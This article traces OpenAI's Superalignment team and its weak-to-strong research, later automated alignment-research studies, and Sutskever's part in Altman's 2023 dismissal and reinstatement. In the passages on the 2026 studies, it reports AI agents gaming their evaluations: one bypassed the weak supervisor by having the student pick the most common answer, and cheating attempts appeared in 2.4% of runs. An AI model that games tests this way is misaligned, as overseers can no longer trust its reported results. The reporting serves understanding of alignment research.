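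Leike has conceded part of this. In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 post, he wrote that aligning superintelligence was still unsolved, and that his colleagues at Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. He was still more optimistic than ever. He argued that a human-level automated researcher would be doing work that human researchers understand, and that they have found ways to measure progress in many parts of the field. This answers the charge of circularity for the first automated researcher, as long as people check its work. It is less convincing for later ones, whose arguments people may be unable to follow.

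### Later tests

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later gave theoretical support to some of the team's findings. It derives limits on the student's error and finds that the main obstacles are the quality of the weak supervisor and too much training on its labels. Burns and colleagues had seen the effect of too much training in practice, when large students improved at first and then began to copy their supervisors' mistakes.

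The most direct test of the automated researcher came in April 2026 from Anthropic, with the participation of Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, both of whom had worked on the 2023 paper. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of improving weak-to-strong training itself. A model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a student with 4 billion on predicting which chat answers people preferred. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

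The comparison favours the agents because they could submit unlimited attempts to a server that returned their scores. Their best method carried over to other subjects, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Some agents also gamed the test. In mathematics, one ignored the supervisor and had the student choose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. The researchers detected and disqualified these attempts.

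A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), is closer to what OpenAI had in mind. In it, agents trained models to reduce ten known faults, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Anthropic reports that in 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

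Here a weaker AI system aligned a stronger one, at least by the available tests. The result doesn't refute Bowkis and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that benchmarks can measure, so that no fallible human had to judge each fix. Someone still has to decide whether the benchmarks measure the right things. The study covered only those ten faults, and the researchers did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training. They also found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 runs.

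### How the team ended

OpenAI disbanded the team ten months into its planned four years. Leike posted "I resigned" on 15 May 2024, the same week the company announced Sutskever's departure, and explained why two days later. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about its priorities for some time, until they reached a "breaking point" (Popular Science, *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. When OpenAI disbanded the team, it told the remaining members, about 25 people, that they would be moved to other work. Bloomberg reported that the company would fold the team into its broader research efforts (cited in Goldman, 2024).

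*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune report, supported Leike's complaint. About six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work said the team never received close to the promised share. OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Five of the sources said the problem got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start.

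The promise was vague enough for OpenAI to argue that it hadn't broken it. The 20% referred to computing power secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect a fifth of that computing power every year, a twentieth every year, or very little until the fourth year. The announcement also said that other teams would contribute to the work. But OpenAI disbanded the team in the first year, which it would hardly have done if it had meant to deliver most of the computing power later. Kahn's sources are anonymous, and some had reason to be bitter, but their accounts agree with what Leike wrote under his own name.

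OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In a joint post, Altman and Brockman thanked Leike, wrote that the company had to keep improving its safety work, and called for rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. That priority is defensible, but it differs from what the company had announced in July 2023.

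Managers at OpenAI refused the team's requests for more computing power, a problem Leike had not expected. In 2022 he considered the objection that automated research would speed up AI in general as much as alignment. He answered that researchers could then put more computing power into alignment whenever their methods fell short, since extra resources are "much easier to request" than a halt to other people's work.

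Sutskever might have got a different answer. Kahn's sources said he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win such arguments, and that after November 2023 he had no access to its work or role in directing it. He therefore led the team for less than five months, and its main paper came out after he had stopped. Three more people who co-wrote it, Burns, Kirchner and Jeff Wu, had left OpenAI by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

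Sutskever testified on 11 May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he said the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term". He was not a neutral judge, because he had co-led the team and by then ran a competitor. But he had already acted on that view in 2023, when he made the team's problem his main research.

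## Why did Sutskever move to remove Altman, and then help to bring him back?

Sutskever said in a deposition (an interview under oath) that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the board voted on it. The deposition took place on 1 October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The copy posted online, *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, has 27 of at least 353 pages and ends just after a lawyer asks why the board took Altman back. Sutskever's trial testimony in May 2026 covers some of what is missing.

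### Waiting for a majority

For a long time Sutskever didn't have the votes on the nonprofit's board to remove Altman. The board once had nine members. In *OpenAI #12* (2025), a blog post on the dismissal, Zvi Mowshowitz counts five of them as loyal to Altman, not including Sutskever. Departures in 2023 then cut the board to six, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. Three were founders: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The other three did not work for the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University centre on security and technology. If Sutskever could persuade all three independent directors, he would have four votes out of six.

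Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and the author of *The Optimist* (2025), wrote that Sutskever had been waiting for such a moment. When a lawyer read him the sentence, Sutskever confirmed it and said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He objected only to the word "planning", because removing Altman had not been feasible before.

Toner testified that the decision to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever contacted her about his concerns, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. She was an unlikely ally, as he had had little contact with her in 2023. That October she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as he remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. He thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He and Altman discussed removing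 her from the board, and Sutskever supported the idea at least once.

Hagey reports that Altman also told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, and that McCauley had said no such thing. Mowshowitz considers this the most serious charge and enough by itself to justify the dismissal. If Hagey is right, Altman misled Sutskever about McCauley's view in order to get Toner removed.

### The Altman memo

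After Sutskever talked to the independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he had thought the appropriate action was "Termination".

He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He also sent the board a second memo, critical of Brockman. His lawyers had a copy but had not given it to Musk's side by the time of the deposition.

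Reuters reported from the trial that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, but this probably compresses what he said. According to the same report, he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and wrote the memo at the board's request, which matches the deposition. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* also says that Sutskever thought about his concerns for a year.

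Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, with whom Sutskever had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that in September 2022 she had written Altman a list of her own complaints, including that constant panic was causing "chaos and churn".

| Charge against Altman | How Sutskever knew | Other evidence |
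|---|---|---|
| He misreported the legal department's view on a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's screenshots | Murati's sworn testimony |
| He set executives against one another, including Murati and Daniela Amodei | Murati told him | Murati testified that Altman did this, in general terms |
| He told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | First hand, at least in part | Hagey's account |
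| He retaliated subtly when Murati criticised him | Murati's screenshots | Hagey writes that he brought the head of HR to their private meetings |
| Y Combinator had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating what an OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, had told her | None in the deposition |

Sutskever didn't ask Lightcap about Y Combinator. He also didn't speak to Jason Kwon, the lawyer in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, or to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between Altman and Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He had fully believed Murati. The memo suggested the directors might want to talk to several other people, including Bob McGrew, but he never discussed with them whether they had.

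He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", a serious concession about the method. But he also said he had learned no facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, so he wasn't withdrawing the charge.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board

The charge about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, has the most evidence behind it. OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board (DSB) reviewed models before release. According to the memo, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said the model did not need DSB review, but Kwon's account was different.

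In May 2026, the court heard Murati's version in a recorded, sworn deposition. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that Murati checked with Kwon, found that his account did not match Altman's, and made sure the model went through the DSB to be safe. She answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

Murati's testimony is stronger evidence than a screenshot in a memo, because she was a party to the conversation and risked a charge of perjury. But it isn't independent confirmation, since she was also Sutskever's source. Kwon, the company's top lawyer, would be the independent witness, and Hagey reports that he denied saying what Altman attributed to him. His denial supports Murati's account but doesn't rule out a misunderstanding. Altman said there had been "misunderstandings" and testified that he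 "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Sutskever knew much less than the memo implied. In 2025 he could not say whether the model had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to, though he said, "Back then, I thought I knew it."

### Pachocki

Sutskever had direct knowledge of the episode involving Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher who would replace him as chief scientist in 2024. According to Hagey, Altman promised each man that he could direct the company's research, and the resulting confusion wasted months of work. The memo listed this as an example of Altman lying, "undermining Ilya" and setting Pachocki against him. Asked what the lie was, Sutskever said Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

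Murati was also concerned that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, as the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. Some of these instances may not have been lies. A manager who wants to keep two ambitious scientists may be vague with both, and each may hear a promise. Sutskever made a similar complaint about an older dispute, when Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these demands, which is a charge of weakness rather than dishonesty.

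### The dismissal

On 16 November 2023 Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. The independent directors had their own reasons. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman had told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. He also had not told them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and they were surprised to learn that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up fund.

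The next day, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired and that an announcement would follow shortly. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article about Hao's book, says Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to watch a Formula One race. Altman asked what he could do to help. The announcement said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as a director.

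Hagey writes that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer and was astounded when they did not. Under oath, he denied expecting cheers but said he had not thought staff would "feel strongly either way". His account is more reliable here, since he never spoke to Hagey for the article in which she made the claim. It is not much more flattering, because he had thought about removing Altman for a year and had apparently given little thought to how several hundred employees would react.

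The directors made things worse by refusing to explain themselves. Hagey says they kept quiet partly to protect Murati as their source, although they had not told her their reasons either. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" on what Altman had been less than candid about, and described the dismissal as "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Sutskever himself said the board was inexperienced, had rushed, and had taken poor legal advice.

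The law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board hired in December 2023, reached a similar judgement about the process. It interviewed dozens of people, including Sutskever, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that a breakdown of trust had led to the dismissal, and that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It also found that the board had been within its rights to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

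That last finding means that the board could have kept Altman, but it doesn't establish which of the memo's charges were true. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings when it announced that he would rejoin the board.

### What did Ilya see?

Many people outside OpenAI guessed that Sutskever had seen something frightening in its lab. Mollman (2023) traces the question of what he had seen to Musk, who wanted to know what had scared Sutskever so much that he wanted to fire Altman. The Verge's *Chaos and lies* recalls that "What did Ilya see?" became a meme.

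Little evidence supports the idea that a sudden discovery prompted the decision. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, and changes to the board explain why he acted when he did. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. The published parts of the memo are about management. Most of its 52 pages are not public, which is a reason for caution but not evidence of a discovery.

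A better argument is that he feared what Altman would do with AGI. According to Hao's book, as quoted by Slashdot, he told three directors that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". Geoffrey Hinton, his former teacher, told Bloomberg that people like Sutskever had wanted large resources for safety, while people like Altman, who were interested in profits, had not (Fortune, 2024). But Hinton was describing the general dispute from outside the company.

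Mowshowitz argues that the dismissal wasn't about AI safety, and that Altman's allies claimed it was to discredit people who worry about safety. He is one of those people, so he has an interest in clearing them of blame, but the testimony mostly supports him. Murati described her criticism as "completely management related", and Toner spoke of a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and resistance to oversight. Sutskever said at the trial that a company whose executives don't have correct information is in no position to reach "any grand goal", which for him included safe AGI.

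Distrust of Altman is therefore the best-supported explanation, and Sutskever's fears about AGI explain why he thought the problem was so serious. He and Brockman had told Altman in 2017 that they couldn't fully trust his judgement, and Sutskever had long worried about one person controlling AGI. It is much easier to conclude that an unreliable manager has to go at a company that expects to build the most powerful technology in history than at most others. Hao emphasizes Sutskever's fears about AGI and Hagey emphasizes Altman's management, but the two accounts are compatible.

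Loss of standing probably played a part too. According to Hagey, the promises to Pachocki led Sutskever to start looking for a way to replace Altman. Sutskever complained in his own memo that Altman had undermined him. A personal motive doesn't make the charge false, but it may help explain why he so readily believed everything Murati told him.

In 2025 Sutskever testified that whoever ends up running AGI will most likely be very good with power, and that it would be hard for "a saint" to get the job. He compared choosing that person to choosing between politicians.

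### Changing sides

Over the weekend after the dismissal, Toner told the board about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had made the first approach. He joined a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, and was "very unhappy" about the proposal. The other directors were "a lot more supportive", he said, Toner most of all. The talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. When a lawyer asked why he had opposed the merger, Sutskever said only, "I just didn't want to."

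OpenAI's executives also told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with OpenAI's mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that point "the answer was definitely 'No' for me." They disagreed about the nonprofit's purpose. If the mission is to make AGI go well, the company is only a means to that end, and a board that would never risk the company can't discipline the person who runs it.

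Murati, meanwhile, was working to bring Altman back. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages on Sunday evening and into Monday, according to Field, and the board replaced her as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. More than 750 employees, starting with Murati, then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to a new Microsoft subsidiary. Toner later testified that Murati had held back to see which side would win, without realizing that she was shaping the outcome herself.

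Early on Monday 20 November, Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning because "Ilya signed our petition." His signature mattered most because he was one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. That day he also announced that he "deeply regrets" his role and threatened to quit unless the board resigned, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) report in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. He was still a director, so he was demanding his own resignation as well as his allies'. The next day the board agreed to rehire Altman, and Sutskever voted for it.

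He told the court that he had signed to save the company. "I felt like I put my life into it," he said, and he didn't want it to be destroyed. This fits what he said about Toner's remark and the merger, and he could have signed without changing his mind about Altman. At the trial he still defended his reasons for the dismissal, though he seems to have regretted the result.

Musk's lawyers suggested that Sutskever's shares gave him another motive. Sutskever said that on that Saturday he had not been concerned about losing them, and his own lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth. At the trial he put his stake at about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion in May 2026. Neither figure shows its value in November 2023, but he clearly had a lot to lose if OpenAI collapsed.

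Money and loyalty to OpenAI would each have led Sutskever to sign, so it's impossible to tell from his signature which mattered more. He had started the crisis himself and later left the company, but this is only weak evidence that money wasn't his main motive, because he hadn't expected the dismissal to cause a revolt and he kept a stake after leaving. He also had reasons to be careful as a witness, since he still held those shares and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

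### Departure and verdict

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, six months after the crisis, having played little part in the company's work in the meantime. In his statement he called OpenAI's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that it would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman, Brockman and Murati. This is hard to reconcile with his memo, in which he had asked for Altman's removal on the grounds that Altman lied. The memo is a better guide to what he thought, because he had meant to keep it secret, while farewell statements are usually polite.

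When asked under oath why he had left OpenAI, Sutskever said that he had "a big new vision" and that a new company suited it better. He did not mention Altman. In June 2024 he announced the company, Safe Superintelligence, to do what he called a new and different kind of research. By late 2025 it had raised more than $3 billion and was valued at $32 billion, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*.

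Musk's case against OpenAI ended in May 2026, when nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Because the verdict was about the deadline, it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, whether Altman had lied to his colleagues, or whether Sutskever and the other directors had been right to dismiss him.
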